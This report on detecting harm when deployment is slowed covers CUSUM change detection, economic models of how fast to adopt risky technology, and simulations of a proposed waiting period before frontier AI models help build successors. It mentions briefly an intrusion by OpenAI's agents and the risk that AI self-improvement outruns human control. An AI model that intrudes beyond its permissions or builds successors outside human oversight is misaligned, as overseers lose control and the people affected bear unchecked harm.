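Two cases at the AI company Anthropic show how long it can take to discover harm. In August and early September 2025, users reported worse answers from its Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that the problem first looked like normal variation in performance but turned out to be three separate faults. In spring 2026, users complained about the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company investigated for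 about a month, traced the complaints to three changes in its software, and had fixed all three by 20 April. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes the company's account, observes that two months of complaints had been grounded in real problems. One change, released on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Releasing that change to a random tenth of users would have reduced the daily harm, but it would also have produced far fewer extra complaints, making them harder to notice among the usual ones.

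Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1920s as sequential or "quickest" change detection. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside set limits. That works well for large changes but ignores earlier measurements. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time, a procedure that became known as CUSUM ("cumulative sum").

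Suppose that a health authority counts hospital admissions each day. The count varies around its usual level with a standard deviation, σ, of 10, and a faulty product then adds μ = 10 admissions a day. The CUSUM procedure works as follows:

1. Take the day's admissions above the usual level and subtract half the increase being looked for, which is 5.
2. Multiply the result by μ/σ², which is 0.1 here, to get the day's score.
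3. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The daily score averages −0.5 under normal conditions and +0.5 once the product is doing harm, so the total stays near zero until the harm begins and then climbs. With a threshold of ln γ, the first false alarm comes after at least γ days of monitoring, on average. For γ = 1,000, the threshold is about 6.9, and a total that climbs by 0.5 a day reaches it in about 14 days.

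A lower threshold finds the harm sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulated an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM procedure detected the increase 60 measurements after it began. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at measurement 112, before the increase began at measurement 500.

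For an increase of μ against normally distributed noise, the approximate formulas are

delay ≈ 2σ² × ln γ / μ²

damage before detection ≈ 2σ² × ln γ / μ

The delay depends on the square of μ because, when the increase is smaller, there is less extra harm to see each day and each day's reading also deserves less weight as evidence. If the authority halves the use of the product, μ falls from 10 to 5 and the average daily score on harmful days falls from 0.5 to 0.125. According to these formulas, the delay then rises from about 14 days to 55, and the damage before detection doubles from about 138 extra admissions to 276.

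A cleverer way of adding up the same daily counts would not solve this. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that, as false alarms become rare, simple rules come close to the shortest possible average delay in the worst circumstances. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proved that Page's procedure is exactly optimal on that measure at any rate of false alarms. The proof covers independent measurements whose distributions before and after the change are known. In practice less is known, so detection will usually be slower.

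### Where the approximation breaks down

The formulas are accurate only when the average time between false alarms is much longer than the time needed to find the harm. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) solves the underlying equations numerically instead. The results below apply its delays to the health authority, with a false alarm every 1,000 days on average. The damage is the delay multiplied by the extra admissions per day.

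| Slowdown factor (k) | Extra admissions a day | Delay by the formula | Delay by numerical solution | Damage by the formula | Damage by numerical solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 days | 10 days | 138 | 103 |
| 2 | 5 | 55 days | 31 days | 276 | 153 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,382 days | 243 days | 1,382 | 243 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 138,000 days | 819 days | about 13,800 | 82 |

At half speed, the damage is about 1.5 times the full-speed level, compared with the doubling the formula predicts. At one-tenth speed, it is 2.4 times that level. The formula predicts a factor of ten, but even the smaller increase is a serious failure for a measure meant to reduce damage. At one-hundredth speed, the damage falls below the full-speed level because an alarm sounds every 1,000 days on average even if nothing is wrong.

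That last alarm is hardly evidence of harm, since it comes after 819 days with the harm and 1,000 days without it. It counts as detection only if someone then investigates thoroughly enough to find the cause. In that case the alarm works much like an audit every few years, which the authority could schedule instead.

Ordinary control charts may do worse than these figures because nobody adjusts them when the activity slows down. The statistical software company JMP publishes the performance of its default CUSUM chart, which gives a false alarm every 465 measurements on average. The chart takes an average of 10.4 measurements to detect an increase of one standard deviation, 38 for half a standard deviation and 139 for a quarter. Each halving of the daily harm therefore multiplies the total harm before detection by about 1.8. A Shewhart chart takes 44, 155 and 281 measurements for the same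 increases, but it is slightly faster than CUSUM for increases of three standard deviations or more. Slowing an activity can therefore turn a large harm that a Shewhart chart would detect quickly into a small one that it detects much later than a CUSUM chart would.

These delays are averages for a harm that begins when monitoring does. That is the worst case for CUSUM, because its running total starts at zero. If the harm begins long after monitoring does, the average delay falls from 243 days to about 206. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains that, among procedures with equally rare false alarms, none gives the shortest delay for every possible starting date. The calculations also assume that the harm starts suddenly and stays constant, and that variation is independent from day to day. Xie and colleagues list several ways real data violate these assumptions, including networks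 whose sensors or users influence one another. A run of bad days during an influenza outbreak, for example, could look like the effect of a faulty product.

### One formula for all three cases

A single formula covers fixed dates, fixed numbers of exposures and constant noise. It is this report's own derivation. Let L be the detection latency at full speed, and suppose that slowing the activity by a factor of k changes the latency to L × k^a. The damage before detection is then r × L × k^(a − 1), and

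total damage = r × L × k^(a − 1) + r × response time / k

The exponent a is 0 for a fixed date, 1 for a fixed number of exposures and 2 for constant background noise. The invented activity has a latency of 16 days at full speed, a response time of 14 days and a tolerance of 500 units. Its total is 3,000 units at full speed in all three cases, but the totals differ widely at half speed.

| How people recognise the harm | a | Latency at half speed | Damage before detection | Total damage | k needed to stay within 500 |
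|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | 0 | 16 days | 800 | 1,500 | 6 |
| After a fixed number of exposures | 1 | 32 days | 1,600 | 2,300 | None is enough |
| Against constant background noise | 2 | 64 days | 3,200 | 3,900 | None is enough |

Slowing down can still help when a is 2 if the response takes longer than detection at full speed. The total is lowest when k is the square root of response time divided by L. If people could recognise the harm in two days at full speed but needed 28 to stop it, the best k would be about 3.7, which would halve the total from 3,000 to about 1,500. At k = 14, the total would be back at 3,000, and slowing the process further would cause more harm than leaving it at full speed. People who assume that a stricter limit is safer could easily miss this.

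The exponent, a, depends partly on the source of the background noise. A health authority that monitors all hospital admissions sees the same variation however few people use the faulty product, so a is 2. An insurer that monitors only complaints about its automated decisions sees less background noise when it decides fewer claims. If those complaints are independent of one another, halving their number halves the variance, σ², and the delay formula gives an exponent of 1. If σ instead falls in proportion to speed, as μ does, the exponent is 0. This might happen when the same few large customers cause most of the variation. Operators should therefore check whether a cap would also reduce the background noise in the data they monitor for harm before they impose it.

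No real process has the same exponent at every speed. The numerical delays for the health authority correspond to an exponent of about 1.6 between full speed and half speed, 1.3 between one-half and one-tenth, and 0.5 between one-tenth and one-hundredth. Using the approximate delays instead of the numerical ones can reverse a decision. With a response time of 14 days, the approximate delays imply that half speed raises the total from 278 admissions to 346, while the numerical delays imply that it lowers the total from 243 to 223. The formula is useful for seeing which way a throttle may fail, but anyone choosing a cap should simulate the detector at the proposed speed.

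### Concentrating exposure

The same throttle can expose different groups of people. The health authority could allow one-hundredth of the planned use by giving the product to one in every hundred intended recipients across the country, or to all intended recipients in one district out of a hundred. The number of people harmed each day is the same, but the harm is easier to detect in the single district if somebody monitors it separately, because there is far less background illness there.

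If the hundred districts are of equal size and their admissions vary independently, the standard deviation is 1 in each district and 10 for the country. When the product is spread thinly across the country and causes 0.1 extra admissions a day, the harm takes 819 days to detect and causes 82 extra admissions in that time. If the same 0.1 occurs in a single district, where there is less variation to hide it, detection takes 243 days, according to the delays that Moustakides and colleagues calculated, and there are 24 extra admissions. Using the product fully in 25 districts would reveal the harm in 31 days, after 76 extra admissions. Using it fully in either one or 25 districts therefore causes less harm before detection than the 103 extra admissions at full speed, whereas spreading a tenth of the use across the country would have caused 243.

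Nationwide variation, such as an influenza season, would still distort the count in a single district. The authority can remove it by subtracting the count in a comparison group, which the season also affects. But the comparison group adds random variation. A group of equal size doubles the variance and so roughly doubles the delay, while one eight times as large increases the variance by only an eighth.

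*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* shows why a drug study may need comparison groups. Its investigators planned to follow 1,250 patients who received methoxyflurane, a painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 cases even if the drug was harmless, so the rule alone could not show whether it harmed the liver. They added a group of similar size treated over the same period and another of 10,000 patients from a different period.

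Both groups need equally careful observation. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that doctors who examine one group more closely will find more illness in it, whether or not the drug caused it. They add that inconsistent diagnosis usually has the opposite effect. If doctors apply different criteria for liver damage at random in both groups, the errors dilute a real difference and may conceal it.

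Concentrating early exposure in a small group has drawbacks. A few people bear all of the early risk, and they may not resemble those who would use the product later. Harms that arise only at scale, such as those caused by many AI agents reacting to one another, will not appear in a small group. Concentration also does not reduce the number of exposures needed to find a rare harm, though close observation can raise the share of cases that people recognise. Vaccine programmes and software companies combine these methods in different ways when they release a product in stages.

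### Better detectors and faster responses

An operator who slows an activity down could also accept more frequent false alarms. At one-tenth speed, the health authority would cut its detection delay from 243 days to 56 by allowing a false alarm every 100 days instead of every 1,000. At full speed, the same change would save only about four days. The authority would also have to carry out ten times as many investigations that find nothing.

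Researchers usually fix the rate of false alarms and then look for the shortest delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, starts from a required delay and tries to make false alarms as rare as possible. This approach is useful when we know how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the health authority can tolerate 200 extra admissions and needs 14 days to withdraw the product. At full speed, the product causes 10 extra admissions a day, so 140 occur during the withdrawal. That leaves 60, or six days' worth, for detection. In the numerical results, CUSUM can meet that deadline if the authority accepts a false alarm about every 100 days. If that is too many, the authority needs better data or a faster withdrawal.

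Less noisy data can shorten the delay considerably, because the delay depends on the square of the noise. In the approximate formula, halving σ cuts the delay to a quarter, which exactly offsets the effect of halving μ. More frequent measurement can also help. Xie and colleagues note that a delay of 60 measurements lasts two months at one measurement a day, but one second at 60 measurements a second. This works only if each measurement adds new evidence, so reading the same daily total every hour doesn't help.

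Good measurements are often expensive, but an operator may not need them all the time. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) studies a detector that mixes cheaper measurements with better ones. It proves that this detector's delay is at most a constant longer than that of a detector using only the best measurements, however high the alarm threshold. A fixed extra delay matters little if finding the harm takes months, but it could use up the whole margin if the harm has to stop within minutes.

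When harm multiplies, a detector should also penalize a long delay much more than a short one. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM, due to H. Vincent Poor, for costs that grow exponentially with delay. At every step, it adds a fixed amount to the running total on top of the evidence from the data, so the total drifts faster towards the alarm threshold. The operator must still choose a threshold that keeps false alarms at an acceptable rate.

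Tests before release can find some harms without hurting anyone. In the exposure formula, they reduce h and leave N unchanged, because a dangerous answer in a laboratory reaches no customer. For rare failures, N may be too large to test directly, so Jones and colleagues tried to forecast them from smaller samples. They measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even when most of its answers were harmless. They then took the ten riskiest queries, fitted a line to how risk rose towards the extreme, and extended it to a much larger number of queries.

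When 900 queries were used to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin for setting a cap, but the forecasts may be accurate enough for a developer to predict that a failure unseen in testing will appear on the first day of general use. The forecasts rely on real users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers. If people find new ways to misuse a model after its release, the developer will again have to learn from actual harm.

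Shortening the response time helps whatever the exponent is, because it reduces damage without weakening the evidence. In the earlier invented example, people recognise the harm after 300 exposures. With a response time of 14 days, the activity had to run at one-seventh speed to stay within the tolerance of 500 units. If its operators could stop it within two days of recognising the harm, it could run at full speed and add at most 200 units of damage to the first 300.

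## Economic models of how fast to deploy while still learning

The insurer and the health authority in the earlier examples were running activities that did harm. With a new technology, people often don't know whether it is harmful, and holding it back means losing its benefits if it turns out to be safe. Economists have studied how fast to proceed under this uncertainty since the 1970s. Their recent models of AI give conflicting results, mostly because they make different assumptions about where information about the harm comes from.

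### The value of keeping an option open

Suppose a government can build a dam that would permanently flood a valley. The dam would bring £10 million in the first period. There is a 50% chance that a plant that grows only in the valley yields a medicine. If it does not, the dam is worth another £60 million in the second period. If it does, losing the plant makes the dam a net loss of £40 million in that period.

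Building now is worth £20 million on average, which is £10 million plus half of £60 million minus half of £40 million. Waiting is worth £30 million on average, because botanists will have studied the plant by the second period and the government can choose to build only if the plant is useless, which gives it an even chance of £60 million. A planner who works only with averages expects a dam built in the second period to be worth £10 million, and so wrongly prefers to build now. Economists call the £20 million by which the planner undervalues waiting the option value, or quasi-option value.

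Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea of option value for decisions about developing natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road that threatened public forests around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this option value is mathematically the same as a company's gain from being able to postpone an investment.

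The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains in its guidance that this value exists only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Even then, it may be too small to justify waiting. If the dam brought £25 million in the first period, building at once would be worth £35 million, more than the £30 million from waiting. If the dam brought only the original £10 million in the first period, but the government could remove it and restore the valley at no cost, it could build now, collect that money and keep the dam only if the plant was useless, which would be worth £40 million.

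The example also assumes that the botanists can learn about the plant without a dam. If the £40 million loss would instead come from damage to a fishery, and only flooding could reveal it, waiting would provide no information and be worth £10 million, so building the whole dam would be better. The economist A. Myrick Freeman raised this possibility in 1984. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agreed that it strengthens the case for some development but doubted that it was common. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas biologists can study a plant without destroying its habitat.

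They also asked how much development it takes to learn anything. If flooding a tenth of the valley is enough to show what happens to the fishery, a trial of that size is worth £29 million, while flooding the whole valley is worth £20 million. When people learn through use, a small trial can therefore be better than both waiting and full development. Economists writing about AI have returned to the same dispute.

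### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The two are equally productive at first, but the new one improves faster. Nobody knows whether or when the new technology will lead to a disaster. The damage in each sector that uses it is proportional to how capable the technology has become, so a later disaster does more damage. After a disaster, every sector would be better off switching back, but some can't. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that language models may be impossible to remove from secondary schools even once it is clear that they harm learning.

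Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If the initial probability is p, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of λ a year, the probability after t quiet years is

p × e^(−λt) / (p × e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, p is 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability that one is coming falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. It falls just as fast if no sector uses the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

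A sector should switch when

yearly gain > chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to go back × lifetime loss if it can't

The sectors with the smallest potential losses therefore switch first. The others follow as a disaster becomes less likely and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Adoption usually accelerates because each time the probability of a disaster halves, society can accept roughly twice the potential loss, so the acceptable loss grows at an increasing rate.

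In the numerical example, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half of the sectors using the new technology can't return to the old one, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. The formula gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened.

| Year | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
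|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The better technology should spread more slowly from some point between years 20 and 30, a result Acemoglu and Lensman call paradoxical. They attribute it to the damage, which also grows faster when the technology improves faster. At their discount rate of 4%, a permanent yearly loss that starts at £1 has a present value of £71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and £500 if it grows by 3.8%. Starting a few years late loses little by comparison, because most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future and society still gets them.

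This reversal is sensitive to the discount rate. The £500 figure is so large because the 3.8% growth rate is almost as high as the 4% discount rate. With a 6% discount rate, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster-improving technology and 31 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster improvement always reduces adoption after some date, but with a 6% discount rate, adoption is already complete by then. They also show that the effect is the opposite in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output.

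When AI is improving quickly, a company may also have reasons to wait that are unrelated to public harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business that fears getting locked into a system that will soon be outdated. Expecting better AI in the future can make that business more eager to use AI eventually but less willing to deploy it fully today. In the model, running a pilot is the better choice when staff can apply what they learn from it to later systems.

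### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that a pause may be the wrong precaution because some harms become visible only when people use a technology, so delay postpones their discovery as well as the harms themselves. Gans's example is a social media algorithm that seems innocuous in the short run but changes behaviour once many people use it, an effect that would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

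In the model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the first period equals adoption in that period as a share of full adoption, so half-scale use gives a 50% chance of discovery and full use makes it certain. This resembles the kind of harm, described in the previous section, that people recognise after a certain number of exposures, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster arrives on a date that doesn't depend on use.

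Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 30% chance that the technology is harmful and does damage of 36 per period. The expected damage of 10.8 slightly exceeds the benefit, so a planner who could learn nothing would reject the technology. If the planner can withdraw it later, however, full adoption is worthwhile. It loses 0.8 on average in the first period but reveals whether the technology is safe. The 70% chance of a benefit of 10 in the second period is worth 6.3 today if the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Full adoption is therefore worth 5.5, compared with zero for not adopting. Half adoption is worth less than full adoption because it may leave the harm undiscovered.

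This result depends on reversibility. If the planner had to keep the technology even after discovering the harm, full adoption would lose 1.5 on average. The planner would then do best to adopt at about 44% of full scale, which offers some chance of discovery and limits the permanent damage.

Gans's reversible case also makes learning look cheaper than it may be in practice, as three changes to the example show:

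- **Greater damage while people are learning.** If a harmful technology did damage of more than about 54 in the first period, instead of 36, full adoption would no longer be worthwhile. Learning can secure only the later benefits of a safe technology, here worth 6.3, while the damage during the trial has no such limit. A longer future helps the case for speed. If a safe technology would stay in use forever, those later benefits would be worth 63, and full adoption would be worthwhile up to damage of about 243.
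- **Damage that outlasts the technology.** In the model, withdrawal ends all harm. If more than about 57% of the first period's damage recurred in the second period after withdrawal, full adoption would be worse than none. People can switch off a chatbot, for example, but they can't make its users forget a false accusation.
- **Slow withdrawal.** If removing the technology took half of the second period, the value of full adoption would fall from 5.5 to about 2.

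The value of speed therefore depends on responding to harm quickly and repairing it, as well as on discovering it quickly. Gans recommends investing in ways to limit harm after it appears, such as better cybersecurity and tools against misinformation. In the reversible case, these investments also weaken the argument for rapid adoption, because the planner has less reason to adopt quickly for an early warning when the technology does less damage.

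### Why the two models disagree

Gans's model can also represent people discovering a harm as time passes, which he calls "lab learning", so we can change one assumption at a time. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period, as a share of full adoption. It keeps the benefit of 10 and the damage of 36, and assumes that a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding a real harm during that period. The figures come directly from the payoffs in the 2024 draft because its formulas for the best choice contain algebraic errors.

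| Chance that the technology is harmful | People learn through use and can reverse adoption | People learn through use and can't reverse adoption | People learn with time and can reverse adoption | People learn with time and can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

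At a 30% chance of harm, the best policy ranges from full adoption to none across the columns, even though the benefit, damage and odds are the same in each. Gans's argument for speed is strongest in the first column, and Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay applies to the last. The two sides could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about how fast to deploy it.

Whether reversibility or the way people learn matters more depends on how worried people are at the start. At 25%, the average benefit exceeds the average damage, so a planner who can reverse the decision adopts fully however people learn, and only irreversibility justifies holding back. At 30%, the planner expects a loss and adopts in the first period only if use provides information.

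Neither model covers the worst case from the previous section, in which slower use makes a harm so hard to tell from ordinary variation that it does more total damage before anyone detects it.

### Learning in both ways at once

Many harms depend on both scale and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, represent this on a grid. One axis is the level of the technology, meaning how far a company has developed or deployed it, and the other is time. Each point stands for what people would know after reaching that level by that date. As with drug trials, a million users for a month and a thousand users for a year may reveal different problems. Both results together may still miss a harm that appears only after a million people have used the technology for a year.

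The level in their model can never fall. The company chooses the path, but its interests differ from society's because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. A regulator wants to restrain the company but doesn't know exactly what it knows or wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the level of deployment at each date that depends on what the regulator has learned. A regulator might allow 1,000 users in January and plan for 10,000 in February, but keep the limit at 1,000 if an unexplained fault appears. The company can go more slowly. To set the caps, the regulator works out the deployment path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

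Their first theorem is that no other rule or tax guarantees society a better result in the worst case, across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows. In the worst case the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no policy can beat the regulator's own path. If the company knows more and stays below the cap, society does at least as well, because the company is more willing than society to gamble, and a step that looks too risky to the company is therefore too risky for society as well. The theorem covers only the worst case, so a regulator who knew the company well might do better on average with another policy.

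The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A company might expect the regulator to give way once the technology is widespread, or might change its behaviour to influence later rules. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and leaves the regulator no reason to replace it later.

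Assuming that deployment is irreversible is realistic when a developer has published an AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because nobody can recall the copies. The assumption is less realistic when a company runs the model on its own computers and can cut off access within hours. In that case, a policy that allowed deployment to be scaled back might permit earlier growth.

To adapt the cap as the technology advances, the regulator must also receive reports of faults, test results or records of use. Without them, it can only set a timetable in advance. The theorems don't specify the numbers in that timetable either, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where to set the limits, and who should set them, to democratic debate.

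They add that slow growth can also give people time to make a technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. Their theorems still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, provided that making it safe is no easier at a larger scale. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares the benefit of this extra time with the hazards of waiting.

### Limited tests, and why a tax may not be enough

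Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, accept that people learn through use, but assume that a limited test may provide enough information. In the first period, a developer gives an AI system to some or all of the population. In the second, it can release the system to everyone or withdraw it. The chance that a test produces information is

(number of testers / number needed for certainty)^α

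where α is between 0 and 1, so the first testers add the most. If certainty takes 10,000 testers and α is 0.5, then 100 testers give a 10% chance of learning something and 2,500 give a 50% chance. Even after a successful test, people remain somewhat uncertain about the system's effects.

When the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, the best policy is immediate release. Otherwise, the regulator should require a test large enough to be informative but small enough to limit harm to the public while it runs, balancing the value of the information against that harm. The regulator then approves or withdraws the system based on the results.

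A test like this removes much of the conflict between caution and learning. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of harm, if using the technology at 1% of full scale were certain to reveal the harm, the test would be worth 6.3, slightly more than the 5.5 from full adoption. But if damage at full scale were 100 per period, full adoption would lose 13.7 on average, while the test would still be worth 6.1.

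Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm a product does to others, which gives its maker a reason to be careful. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this works if developers and regulators agree about the risk, but fails if developers are more optimistic. Suppose a developer earns £10 per user, and the regulator expects £15 of harm to others per user while the developer expects only £5. A law that makes the developer pay for actual damage won't deter it, because it still expects to make £5 per user. Limited liability makes the problem worse, since a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

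The regulator could instead charge developers in advance for the expected harm. If a system is plainly too dangerous, a tax equal to its price removes any reason to sell it. Setting the size of a test is harder. An optimistic developer overrates both the safety of the system and the value of a wide trial, so it needs a higher tax than a cautious one. But the regulator can't observe what developers believe, and all of them have an incentive to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate would so leave some tests too large and others too small.

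A direct limit on the number of testers avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated tax would also work if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number of testers, but such a tax is effectively a limit too.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) is more favourable to liability, finding that in many cases making companies pay for actual harm works better than restricting them in advance. Everyone in his model starts with the same estimate of the danger, so the result is compatible with that of Guerreiro and colleagues. A government therefore has good reason to rely on liability if it trusts developers' judgement of risk, but a stronger case for compulsory tests if it considers them overconfident.

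Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about its risks. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. It shows that a company may limit a release without being legally required to, but one case can't show whether companies choose the right scale or stop when the results are bad.

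Their treatment of irreversible releases is less convincing. They model such a release as a single decision with no later period, so a test has no value. But a release may be irreversible for its first users without committing everyone else. It can then be worth making for the information, just as flooding a tenth of the valley was, even though that was also permanent.

### What the models assume and leave unmeasured

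| Model | What produces information | What people can undo | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and Fisher; Henry | Time or separate research | Nothing once development starts | Society, which also makes the decision |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time without a disaster | Adoption in some sectors but not others | Society; companies take account of only part of it |
| Gans, on the speed of adoption | Use, with laboratory research as an alternative | All adoption in one version, none in the other | Society, which also makes the decision |
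| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both use and time | Nothing, although further growth can stop | Society; the company gains more from success or suffers less from failure |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A test on a limited number of users | The whole release, in the main version | Society; the developer feels little or none of it and underestimates it |

Companies may adopt a technology faster than is socially desirable because they don't bear all the harm it does. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, companies count only the square root of the social damage, so those in a sector that could do damage of four times its output act as if the figure were two. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the formula then gives full adoption after about 30 years instead of 43. A uniform tax could slow adoption, but it couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt. Social media companies might still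 be among the first, because disinformation could be profitable for them even while being disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

None of these models measures how quickly people learn about the harms of AI, either from use or from the passage of time. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. They set its probability at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to include lesser harms. The models don't estimate how much AI use society could reverse or how long a withdrawal would take. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economy, detection latency and response time are both zero, because people recognise a disaster the moment it happens and every sector that can go back does so at once.

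We also don't know how many users it takes to reveal a harm, and knowing this could settle much of the dispute. If a few thousand are enough, a developer can learn quickly while exposing few people, and has little reason to choose between a pause and a full release. If the harm appears only when almost everyone uses the technology, only a full release would reveal it. The case for a full release then depends on whether people could still reverse it and repair the damage.

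## Simulations of a waiting period for frontier AI models

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit does not specify how many users or days a regulator should allow. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models in existence. One of the law's five principles is a speed limit. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Within two days, forecasters had published two sets of simulations of this waiting period.

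### The loop that the wait would slow

AI companies use their own models to write code and, increasingly, to do research, so each better model speeds up work on the next. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this loop, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The essay's other reason for slowing down was an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July, which a later section describes.

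Models can take part in the loop to different degrees. For years, companies have used them to write code that filters data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next one, with no human taking part or understanding how. Amodei wants a waiting period to keep companies from reaching that extreme. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay that sets the period at 60 to 90 days initially and lets a qualified agency lengthen it substantially.

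Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself as an experiment. During that time, its researchers may use a new frontier model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Safety researchers therefore have a better model than capability researchers for two weeks. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

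The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay. This was a one-off postponement, whereas the 14-day wait would apply to every new frontier model.

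### What the simulations found

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives results from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model of the period in which AI speeds up its own development. The paper's endpoint is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

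| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of figures are consistent, but both come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions.

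They also rest on two favourable assumptions about the 60-to-90-day rule: that it starts in January 2027, and that it covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland himself calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that made ten small upgrades, none of them significant by itself, might never have to wait. Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) addresses this with a rule that would compare each new version with the last one to complete its wait, so small upgrades would add up until they triggered another wait.

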